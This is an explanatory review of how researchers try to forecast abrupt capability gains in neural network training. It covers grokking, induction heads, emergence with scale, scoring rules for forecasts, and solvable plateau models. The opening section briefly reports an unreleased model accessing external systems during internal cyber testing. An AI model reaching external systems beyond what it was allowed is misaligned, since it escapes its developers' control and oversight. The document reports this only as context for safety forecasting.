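# Predicting when a neural network will gain a capability, before it happens in training

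## What counts as predicting a transition in advance?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps until the program does its task well. Most of the improvement is gradual, but sometimes a network shows no trace of an ability for a long stretch of training and then gains it within a short one. Sometimes, too, every small model in a family fails at a task and a somewhat larger one succeeds. A *transition* here means an abrupt gain in a measured ability, either within a short stretch of training or over a small increase in scale. Researchers can describe many transitions in detail afterwards, but whether anyone can predict when one will happen depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction.

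Developers have a financial interest in predicting when a capability will appear. A *plateau*, a stretch of training in which some ability hardly changes, costs as much per step as any other part of the run, and developers must decide whether to keep paying for it. The safety interest is more pressing. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, warn that harmful abilities may appear in large models without having existed in smaller ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whatever the release plans, so a developer who discovers the crossing afterwards has already continued development without them. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber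 testing. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Runs, checkpoints and seeds

A training run takes a network from random initial weights to its final weights. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the training procedure computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. The procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and its loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

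During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*, and the spacing between them limits how precisely anyone can date an event later. Pythia, a public family of language models that many researchers use for this purpose, has 154 checkpoints per run of 143,000 steps, taken at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step. If an ability appears at step 5,400, an outsider can see only that it was absent at step 5,000 and present at step 6,000.

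The *random seed* is the number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra runs at each of five Pythia sizes, changing only the seed, so each size now has ten runs. Such sets are the closest the field has to repeated trials of one experiment. They matter for forecasting because a method that uses only the settings the runs share must predict the same transition date for all ten.

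Nearly all the networks in question are *transformers*, the design behind modern language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and copies in information from the ones with the largest weights. Each layer works on the output of the layers below it, so a head in the second layer can use information that a head in the first layer has copied.

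### Grokking, induction heads and emergence with scale

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. (One divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1.) The network trained on half of all the possible equations, with each number shown as a symbol that gave no information about its value, and was tested on the other half. Within 1,000 steps it answered the training equations almost perfectly. On the test equations it made very little progress until about step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. *Grokking* is this kind of generalisation, long after the network has fitted its training data perfectly, and the gap between the two is the *grokking delay*. To show how late the change can come, Power and colleagues deliberately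 left out weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step and helps networks generalise. Grokking itself is easy to produce, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces it with addition modulo 97.

Language models also go through a transition early in training, when they form *induction heads*. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "sat". It usually depends on a *previous-token head* in a lower layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head can then locate a position that comes just after "cat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains this mechanism in two-layer models and reports that one-layer models never develop it. In models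 with more layers, induction heads form at the same time as the model gets sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the training loss shows a visible bump at that point.

Emergence with scale is plotted against model size instead of training steps. Ganguli and colleagues note that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The general loss of such models still falls smoothly as they grow, because one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on a single task to daily weather, which varies much more than a seasonal average. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller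 models lack it and larger ones have it.

### How a metric can create a jump

The addition test gives credit only when every digit is right, and that rule alone can make steady progress look abrupt. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) explain why. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the answer has $L$ tokens, then accuracy is roughly $p^L$ (treating the tokens as independent, which is not quite true). With five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 moves accuracy from 3% to 17%, and raising it to 0.9 moves accuracy to 59%. When they scored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of tokens that would need changing, the jump became a smooth curve. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice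 score that gives no partial credit. Small test sets can also hide early progress, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth curve can look like a break when only five models are spread across many orders of magnitude.

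A threshold metric can produce a jump where there was none, but this does not explain every transition. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade a sum, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Other work has found abrupt change even with continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scores on two broad exam benchmarks start to improve only once the pre-training loss falls below a certain level, and this holds for the probability of the correct answer as well as for accuracy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), addition models that differ only in seed still fall into separate clusters when compared by their largest loss on any one token, which is a continuous measure.

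Forecasters have to choose the metric before making the forecast, because it partly determines when the transition occurs. Under the $p^L$ rule, the same network in the same training run reaches 50% accuracy on five-token answers when $p$ is about 0.87, but on ten-token answers only when $p$ is about 0.93. Where $p$ climbs steadily, anyone who logs it can extend the curve and predict the rise in accuracy fairly easily. Switching metrics changes how hard the transition is to predict, but the accuracy curve still matters to people who want correct sums.

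### Whether, when and what

Predicting a capability can mean three different things. The first is predicting whether a particular ability will appear in a given run. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) covers forecasts of this kind, in which the forecaster is given a model, a set of training examples and a description of some failure, and states the probability that training on those examples will produce the failure. The second is predicting when the ability will appear, which is a stronger claim because it has to name a step, a token count or a model size. The third is predicting which abilities will appear when nobody has named them beforehand. Ganguli and colleagues explain that this is so hard because a language model accepts any input, and some abilities stay unknown until someone happens to supply the input that brings them out. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023)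 also distinguishes predicting the abilities of one model of known size and training data from listing everything that such models could ever learn, a set that may have no bound.

The evidence for a forecast can come from the settings, from the run itself or from other runs. Settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the make-up of the data are known before the first step, so they allow the earliest forecasts. Earlier checkpoints of the same run can reveal differences between seeds, but only once training is under way, and the ability's own score is often useless because it is flat during a plateau. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that in cases of grokking, the loss on held-back data at one step may give no indication of what it will be a few steps later. Forecasters therefore look for a *precursor*, an internal structure or measurement that changes before the ability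 appears, or for a *progress measure*, a quantity that changes gradually as the transition approaches while the ability itself does not change. Other runs, either of smaller models or of the same model with other seeds, can also provide evidence, but using them assumes that they resemble the run in question.

### Scoring a forecast

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets scoring rules strict enough to serve as a general standard. The rules first require a fixed event criterion, such as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes 90%. The *event time* is the step or token count at which the criterion is met. A criterion that depends on the run's later history, such as half of its eventual maximum, is fragile. Howe had to abandon that one after a single outlier late in training shifted it. The forecaster reads the log as it grows and may raise one alarm. *Lead time* is the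 event time minus the time of the alarm.

A rule that always raises an alarm at step one would have long lead times, so the score also needs runs in which the ability never appears. An alarm on such a run is a *false alarm*. Ecologists faced the same problem with warning signs of population collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations under constant conditions, selected the 266 that died out by chance, and found that these tended to show the accepted signs of an approaching tipping point. Anyone who studied only the collapses would have wrongly counted these signs as successful predictions. Replicated experiments avoid this error, and small networks are easy to train repeatedly.

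A run that ended too soon is a poor negative run, because the alarm may have been right. Better negatives are runs that cannot gain the ability, such as those of one-layer transformers when the ability is induction. Howe caps false alarms at 5% when choosing thresholds and requires at least five negative runs in both the tuning and testing sets of every split. Other caps are defensible. *Early warning signals* (2013) notes that many false alarms may be acceptable when a missed event would do more harm than they would.

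A signal that gives more lead time isn't necessarily more accurate, as an invented example shows. Researchers track two signals across seven training runs that differ only in random seed. Five of the runs gain the ability and two never do.

| Run | Ability appears (step) | Signal A fires | Signal B fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,980 | 1,950 |
| 2 | 5,600 | 5,580 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 6,200 | 6,180 | 2,000 |
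| 4 | 6,800 | 6,780 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 7,400 | 7,380 | 2,050 |
| 6 | never | silent | silent |
| 7 | never | silent | silent |

Signal A puts the five successful runs in perfect order, so its rank correlation with the event times is 1. But it fires only 20 steps before each event, when the transition has in effect begun, so it is a *nowcast*, a signal that detects a transition as it happens. Signal B gives a median of 4,200 steps' notice, but its rank correlation with the event times is zero. It therefore doesn't forecast when the ability will come, though it is a decent forecast of whether it will, on the thin evidence of two negative runs. A is much better if judged only by correlation, and B is better if judged only by lead time. A's pattern also occurs in real runs, where Howe found that a rule using the training loss ranked runs as well as an internal precursor did, but with only 50 steps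 of lead.

A predicted date also needs an error bar. If a method gives 90% intervals, about 90% of the event times in fresh runs should fall inside them, and this has to be checked. The usual way to set the width is to find the margin that would have covered 90% of the method's errors on one group of runs. Coverage alone isn't enough, because a wide enough interval covers everything. Adding 4,200 steps to each of signal B's alarms gives dates that are wrong by 740 steps on average, and an interval has to be 2,300 steps wide to catch all five events. Guessing step 6,200 every time gives an average error of 720 steps and a width of 2,400. This constant guess is a *baseline*, and signal B does not meaningfully improve on it.

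Forecasts of whether an ability will appear need a baseline too. In *Alignment Forecasting*, only about 22% of the test cases develop the failure, so a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 78% of the time. One remedy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17 on those cases, so a useful forecaster should score lower than that. Here too, a model can rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. In *Where Does EEG Sleep-Onset Forecasting Skill Arise?* (2026), which concerns brain recordings of people falling asleep, a model applied to a new set of recordings ranked moments about as well as before, but its probabilities were 13 percentage points too low on average.

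Fixing the rule before seeing the results matters as much as any of these numbers, because a researcher who already knows the event times and tries enough signals and thresholds can nearly always find a rule that would have predicted them. In Howe's blind tests, the forecaster must fix and publish every constant first, then train fresh runs and score them once.

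## When can the length of a plateau be calculated?

Some networks are simple enough that researchers can write and solve equations for how the weights change. They can then calculate when the plateau will end from the settings and the data alone.

### Linear networks with two layers

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how learning proceeds over time in a network with one hidden layer (two layers of weights). Every unit is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A single layer of weights could compute anything this network can, but the network learns differently because each path from input to output multiplies two weights together.

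Saxe and colleagues first use singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs into independent patterns called *modes*. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with strength $s$. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies the same mathematics to descriptions of living things, where a strong mode separates animals from plants and weaker modes separate birds from fish or flowers from trees.

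For a single mode, let $w_1$ be the weight into the hidden layer and $w_2$ the weight out of it. Gradient descent with small steps changes them according to

$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s - w_1w_2),$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate and $t$ counts passes through the training data. The network's own version of the mode has strength $a = w_1w_2$, which training should bring up to $s$. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so $w_1^2 = w_2^2 = a$, and the product rule gives

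$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = w_2^2(s-a) + w_1^2(s-a) = 2a(s-a).$$

While $a$ is tiny, the factor $a$ on the right keeps its growth tiny too, and this is the plateau. Once $a$ is close to $s$, the factor $s-a$ brings learning to a halt. In between, $a$ rises quickly, and the whole curve is an S-shape, or sigmoid:

$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting strength. Separating the variables and integrating from $a_0$ to some later strength $a_f$ gives the learning time:

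$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{a_f(s-a_0)}{a_0(s-a_f)}.$$

A mode with $s = 1$ that starts at $a_0 = 0.0001$ reaches half strength after about $4.6\tau$. A mode with $s = 0.5$ and the same start takes $8.5\tau$ to reach half of its own final strength. Making the starting value 100 times smaller lengthens the first time only to $6.9\tau$. The rise from 10% to 90% takes $2.2\tau$ from either starting value, so a smaller start lengthens the plateau without slowing the transition. A forecaster therefore needs to know $s$ much more precisely than $a_0$. An estimate of $a_0$ that is twice the true value makes the forecast $0.35\tau$ early, while an estimate of $s$ that is just 10% too low makes it about $0.45\tau$ late.

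Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the delay as feedback between layers. The size of each layer's weight sets how fast the other layer's weight changes, so both change slowly while they are small. A single-layer network has no such feedback and learns fastest at the very start. *A mathematical theory of semantic development* adds that a single-layer network learns essentially all its modes at the same time. A two-layer network learns them one after another if their strengths differ enough, and its loss falls in steps.

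The formula is exact only when the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the starting weights are arranged so that different modes don't compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that started from small random weights, on a task with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features. The formula was a reasonable approximation there, and also for networks whose hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function, though the tanh curve and competition between modes caused some delay. Saxe and colleagues expect the formula's accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

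### Escape from a saddle point

At the start of training, the linear network is close to a *saddle point*. This is a set of weights where the loss is momentarily flat but falls away in at least one direction, like a mountain pass. Near a typical saddle point, the distance $x$ along the escape direction grows in proportion to itself, so $x(t) = x_0e^{\omega t}$ for some growth rate $\omega$. Reaching a distance $x_f$ then takes

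$$t \approx \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\frac{x_f}{x_0}.$$

For the linear network, $x$ is the mode strength $a$ and $\omega$ is $2s/\tau$. If $x_f$ is 1, the example above again gives $4.6\tau$.

Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, proved a result of this form for two-layer networks with tanh-like hidden units. They gave the $m$ hidden units random starting weights with a standard deviation of $m^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma > 1/2$. As $m$ grows, the time until the end of the first descent approaches $\frac{2\gamma-1}{2}\ln m$. In rough terms, each unit starts with a contribution of about $m^{-2\gamma}$, so the $m$ units together contribute about $m^{1-2\gamma}$. This total grows at rate 2, so it reaches order 1 at the stated time. The network then settles on a second plateau, which lasts much longer than $\ln m$, and Chen and colleagues have only a heuristic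 account of how it ends.

The saddle formula also suggests a way to forecast during a run. Suppose we measure $a$ directly in the linear example with $s = 1$. It is 0.0007 at time $\tau$ and 0.0054 at $2\tau$, when the loss has fallen by only about 1%. If we extrapolate this exponential growth, we predict that $a$ will reach 0.5 at $4.3\tau$, and it actually does so at $4.6\tau$. The forecast is good and has a long lead time, but making it requires knowing which combination of weights to measure.

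### Teacher–student networks

In the mid-1990s, Saad and Solla solved a model with nonlinear hidden units that have to specialise (*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*). A fixed *teacher* network with $M$ hidden units labels random inputs, and a *student* network with $K$ hidden units trains on each labelled example once. The student's average error depends only on the overlaps between weight vectors, which measure how similarly two hidden units respond to inputs. When each input has a large number of components $N$, the overlaps follow exact equations in which time is the number of examples divided by $N$.

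The student's hidden units quickly become alike, each overlapping equally with every teacher unit. With three units in each network and a small learning rate, the error stalls at about 0.0203. This *symmetric plateau* is unstable, because tiny differences left over from the random starting weights keep growing until each student unit matches a teacher unit of its own. For student and teacher networks of equal width and a small learning rate $\eta$, the differences grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in a time of

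$$\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2},$$

which is close to $2\pi K/\eta$ for wide networks. With $K = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$ this comes to about 217 examples per input. Saad and Solla start with overlaps below $10^{-12}$, which have to grow by about 27 factors of $e$, so the plateau should last roughly 6,000 examples per input.

Saad and Solla's inputs vary equally in every direction, which is not true of real data. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, let the variance fall off as a power law across $L$ distinct values. For the length of the plateau they adapt a formula that Biehl and colleagues found heuristically in 1996:

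$$\text{length} = \tau_{\text{esc}}\left(C + \ln\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the student's starting weights and $C$ is a constant of order 1. The logarithm again reflects the starting distance, since a random student unit overlaps with a teacher unit by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The escape time $\tau_{\text{esc}}$ scales as $M^2/(\eta L)$ when $M$ and $L$ are large, so more distinct variances shorten the plateau, and enough of them eliminate it. For $L = 1$ the escape time is exactly $M$ times Saad and Solla's, because Worschech and Rosenow's equations divide the learning rate by the number of hidden units. Unequal variances also make the end of the plateau harder to predict, because its height and length can vary from one random start to the next, however many inputs there are.

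In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) found that widening the student hardly shortens the plateau, even though a wider student has more units that could happen to start in a good direction. In their model each hidden unit squares its input, and the student has $p$ hidden units and the teacher $p^*$. The plateau begins after the student's weights settle to a common size. During the plateau, the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit grows at rate $8/(pp^*)$, and the overlap between two student units at rate $16/(p(p+2))$, in units of time that already include the learning rate. In numerical solutions, the learning rate that gave the fastest escape was proportional to $p$, which cancels the $p$ in the student–teacher rate. The loss depends on the squares of these overlaps, so its reduction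 grows as $e^{16t/p^*}$. The student's width changes only the factor multiplying this exponential.

That factor matters little. If the formula holds until the loss has halved, then with a three-unit teacher and starting overlaps of about 0.01, going from 3 student units to 30 makes the loss halve 5% sooner. Keeping the 30 student units and doubling the teacher's width to six delays the halving by about 80%.

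Whether a wider network escapes later depends on how the developer adjusts the learning rate. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that the plateau lengthens in proportion to the student's width in networks like Saad and Solla's. Despite the apparent disagreement, Bocchi and colleagues' rates imply the same thing at a fixed learning rate, because $p$ is in the denominator.

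The length of a plateau also depends on the training algorithm. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, showed that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to leave the plateau when the teacher's hidden units resemble one another. Natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the output, has no plateau in the limit of a low learning rate. A formula derived for one algorithm may therefore not work for another.

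### The information exponent

The saddle formula fails if the loss around the starting point is flatter than at a typical saddle. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analysed this case in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, for problems with one hidden direction in $N$ dimensions. In the simplest case, the label is a known function $f$ of the input's component along an unknown direction, and a single-unit network has to find that direction. The overlap $r$ between the network's direction and the true one is only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ at a random start.

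Near $r = 0$, the average loss is a constant plus terms in $r$, $r^2$, $r^3$ and so on, and some of these may vanish. The *information exponent* $k$ is the power in the first term that doesn't. Ignoring noise, each example then changes the overlap by

$$r_t - r_{t-1} \approx \frac{\delta}{N}\,c\,r_{t-1}^{\,k-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $c$ is a constant. If $k = 1$, the push towards the true direction is constant and the network needs on the order of $N$ examples. If $k = 2$, the overlap grows exponentially, as at a typical saddle, and the number is about $N\ln N$. If $k$ is 3 or more, the early push is extremely weak and the network needs about $N^{k-1}$ examples, give or take logarithmic factors. The equation alone would give $N^{k/2}$ in this last case, but individual examples are noisy. The noise would drown so weak a push unless the step size shrank as $N$ grew, and smaller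 steps mean more examples.

A small change to $f$ can greatly change the length of the plateau. The function $x^3$ has an exponent of 1, as do the common ReLU and sigmoid functions, but $x^3 - 3x$ has an exponent of 3. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, subtracting $3x$ removes the part of $x^3$ that a straight line could fit, which also removes the early push. With $N = 3{,}000$, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples to show a network learning $x^2$ (exponent 2) from random starts, and 90 million for $x^3 - 3x$. When they started the overlap at 0.5 instead, the network learned both functions quickly, in runs of 1.5 million examples each. For any exponent above 1, the search for a noticeable overlap uses nearly all the data once $N$ is large, and the descent afterwards takes only on the order of $N$ examples.

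This result describes how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the problem, but it can't predict when the plateau will end because it leaves out the constants. A higher exponent also makes the plateau's length more sensitive to the starting overlap. In the equation without noise, halving that overlap adds a fixed amount to the length when $k = 2$ but doubles it when $k = 3$. Even for $x^2$, runs from different random starts followed visibly different paths during the search, and larger networks also vary between seeds.

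### A plateau in a small transformer

Transformers are too complicated for any of these solutions. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, instead measured how long a plateau lasted in a small transformer (about 600,000 weights), changing one setting at a time. The model reads a six-character string and a two-character selector, and must produce a four-character answer. Each string has $K$ possible answers, and the selector determines which is right. The lowest loss a model can reach without using the selector is $\ln K$ (2.3 when $K = 10$), which it gets by giving all $K$ answers equal probability. If it uses the selector, it can bring the loss to zero.

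Within a few hundred steps, every run reached a loss very close to $\ln K$. The loss stayed there, often for thousands of steps, and then fell sharply to almost zero. The number of possible answers, $K$, determined the height of the plateau but did not affect its length for a fixed total number of examples $D$. With 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps for $K$ of 5, 10, 20 and 36, and with 20,000 examples it lasted about 3,950. Over ten dataset sizes from 3,000 to 36,000 examples, its length rose from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly as $D^{1.19}$. Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for this exponent.

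Sahasrabudhe also tested seven possible mechanisms and ruled out six:

- The number of possible answers determines the wait. It did not, at fixed $D$.
- Gradients from different groups of examples cancel, so more groups mean a longer wait. The number of groups made no difference.
- The network learns one string at a time. Halfway through the wait, it had reached 80% accuracy on none of 200 sampled strings, and later it learned nearly all of them together.
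- The plateau is a basin with a barrier around it, which noise would help the network to cross. Raising the learning rate, which makes training noisier, lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Smaller batches are noisier too, and the smallest needed 1.8 times as many examples as the best batch size.
- Wrong labels help by disturbing the uniform guesses. Corrupting 20% of them made the wait 16 times longer, though this test is weaker because wrong labels also make the task harder.
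- A linear network is enough. A two-layer linear network was still on the plateau after 30,000 steps.

The remaining idea, that the curvature of the loss grows with $K$, stayed undecided because the measurements were unstable.

The learning-rate result shows that a formula derived for one network may not hold for another. A higher learning rate shortens the plateau in Saad and Solla's model but lengthens it here, so their rule would predict a change in the wrong direction. The saddle formula doesn't transfer easily either. Sahasrabudhe found that the plateau is a saddle, with a downward curvature of about 0.005 along the escape direction. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need 200,000 steps for the displacement along that direction to grow by a factor of $e$, but the network escaped within a few thousand. It trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by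 the recent size of its gradients, so curvature alone doesn't determine the growth rate.

The power law in $D$ is a promising but imprecise forecasting rule. The sweep recorded 1,850 steps at 10,000 examples, from which the power law predicts about 8,500 steps at 36,000 examples. The observed value was 8,750, but that run was also used to fit the exponent. Three runs with different seeds at 36,000 examples averaged 10,867 steps, with a standard deviation of 3,349. Most of the other measurements come from a single seed, and a separate comparison of architectures found an exponent of 1.70 for transformers.

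A measurement taken during training gave earlier warning of the transition than the loss did. Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch and recorded how much the loss rose, which shows whether the network is using them. On average, this rise first appeared with 52% of the wait remaining, plus or minus 14 percentage points. It never appeared in the linear network, which never learned the task, so there was no false alarm. The measurement predicts the timing only roughly, since an alarm at step 1,000 would mean a transition anywhere from about step 1,600 to step 2,900.

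### Inputs that a language model lacks

Before a large run begins, a developer knows the learning rate, the network's width and the distribution of the starting weights, but the other inputs are harder to get.

| Result | Inputs | Unavailable for a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network (Saxe and colleagues) | Learning rate, starting strength, mode strength $s$ | Both strengths, for any given ability |
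| Saddle escape | Starting distance, growth rate | Both, unless someone has identified the escape direction |
| Symmetric plateau (Saad and Solla; Worschech and Rosenow) | Learning rate, starting weights, variances of the inputs, teacher's width | Teacher's width |
| Quadratic networks (Bocchi and colleagues) | Learning rate, starting overlaps, teacher's width | Starting overlaps, teacher's width |
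| Information exponent (Ben Arous and colleagues) | Number of dimensions, shape of the loss near the start | A single overlap in which to expand the loss |
| Selector task (Sahasrabudhe) | Number of examples, constants fitted to earlier runs | The number of examples that bear on an ability, and the constants |

Most of the missing inputs describe what the network has to learn. No teacher network whose hidden units could be counted produced the text on the internet, and nobody can list the modes of a language model's training data that make up three-digit addition. Researchers could measure a growth rate partway through a run, but they would first have to know which internal quantity to follow. For the mode strength $s$, developers may be able to substitute how often a skill comes up in the data, which they can try to count before training. In the solvable models of many skills that Nam and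 colleagues describe, how fast the network learns each skill depends on this frequency.

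## Does a skill's frequency in the data predict when it is learned?

A rule that converted a skill's frequency in the data into the time it is learned would allow very early forecasts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory with such a rule. It suggests that people could forecast capabilities by estimating how often each skill would help to predict the training text.

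### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

In this theory, what a network learns comes in separate units called *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta improve more predictions than others, and a well-trained network acquires the most useful ones first. Their frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most common quantum helps with a fraction of predictions

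$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it. If a network has learned the $n$ most common quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of the missing ones, which is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, learning the hundredth quantum removes only about 0.5% of this loss. Every gain is abrupt, but the steps are so small and numerous that the total loss falls smoothly.

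To predict when a quantum is learned, Michaud and colleagues must also assume that the number of training steps needed is proportional to $1/p_k$. They do not derive this, but it is plausible because a rarer skill contributes less to the average gradient.

### Parity tasks with known frequencies

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on data whose skills they knew, using a task they invented called *multitask sparse parity*. Each of its 500 subtasks has three secret positions in a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether those three bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Another 500 bits indicate which subtask to do. Finding only two of the three positions doesn't help, because the third bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The $k$-th most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$.

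In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. Each subtask also had a rough minimum dataset size, below which the networks didn't learn it. The results for networks of different widths were noisier, possibly because the starting weights affect which subtasks a small network learns.

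Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the missing rule for a simplified network. This network has a ready-made function for every skill and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength is the product of two weights, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, so it follows the same S-shaped curve. Skill $k$ reaches a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its full strength $S$ at time

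$$t_k = \frac{1}{2\eta\, p_k S}\,\ln\frac{S/R_0 - 1}{1/\epsilon - 1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $R_0$ is the starting strength. The logarithm is the same for all skills that start equally weak, so $t_k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$, and therefore to $k^{\alpha+1}$. If frequency falls as $k^{-1.5}$, skill 100 emerges $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, times later than skill 10. A forecaster who saw skill 10 emerge at step 1,000 would expect skill 100 near step 32,000.

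A real network also has to discover the functions, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues trained a network on a single parity skill and found that the simplified model matched it once they slowed the model's learning by a factor of 22. They kept that constant fixed and used the model to predict when a network trained on five skills would begin to learn each one. The $k$th skill's frequency was proportional to $k^{-1.6}$, so the fifth skill should have taken about 13 times as long to emerge as the first. The network began to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer than predicted to finish. Emergence times in a small transformer also followed the expected power law across five runs.

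This counts as a forecast of dates, since anyone could do the calibration and know the frequencies before the main run starts. But the test was easy. It covered only five skills, all designed to be equally hard, and the network learned all of them, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate.

The same calibration also predicts how much data a skill requires. Nam and colleagues estimate that their network needs about 800 examples of a skill to learn it, so it would need a dataset of about 800,000 examples to learn a skill that appears once in every 1,000.

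### Skills extracted from a language model

Ordinary text has no predefined skills, so Michaud and colleagues tried to find them through a model's gradients. The gradient for one prediction shows how to change each weight to improve that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then grouped the tokens by the similarity of their gradients.

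Many of the 400 groups made sense as skills. One contained tokens that were different numbers but all continued a numerical sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law. The way Pythia's loss falls with model size implies that frequencies should fall as $k^{-1.08}$, and the group sizes fell roughly as $k^{-1.24}$.

This is weak evidence. Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2 in the measured exponent, which allows any $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44. Most groups also consist of predictions of the same token, and English word frequencies fall roughly as $k^{-1}$, so similar group sizes might appear even if quanta did not exist. The method assumes that each prediction uses one quantum, but the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions use several. Above all, the comparison includes no learning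 times, so it can't show that the model learned the common skills first.

### Facts that share a circuit

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on made-up biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording varied between biographies. A network soon learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall, then stayed on a plateau before it began to learn which ones belonged to which person. When every person appeared equally often, the length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so this looks like the $1/p_k$ rule.

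Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau, up to a point. The plateau was shortest when a person's frequency was proportional to their rank raised to a power between −0.6 and −0.8, whatever the size of the population. A steeper fall in frequency lengthened it again, probably because the network overfitted to the few most common people. After the plateau, the network took longest to learn the rarest people, so evenly distributed data worked better from then on.

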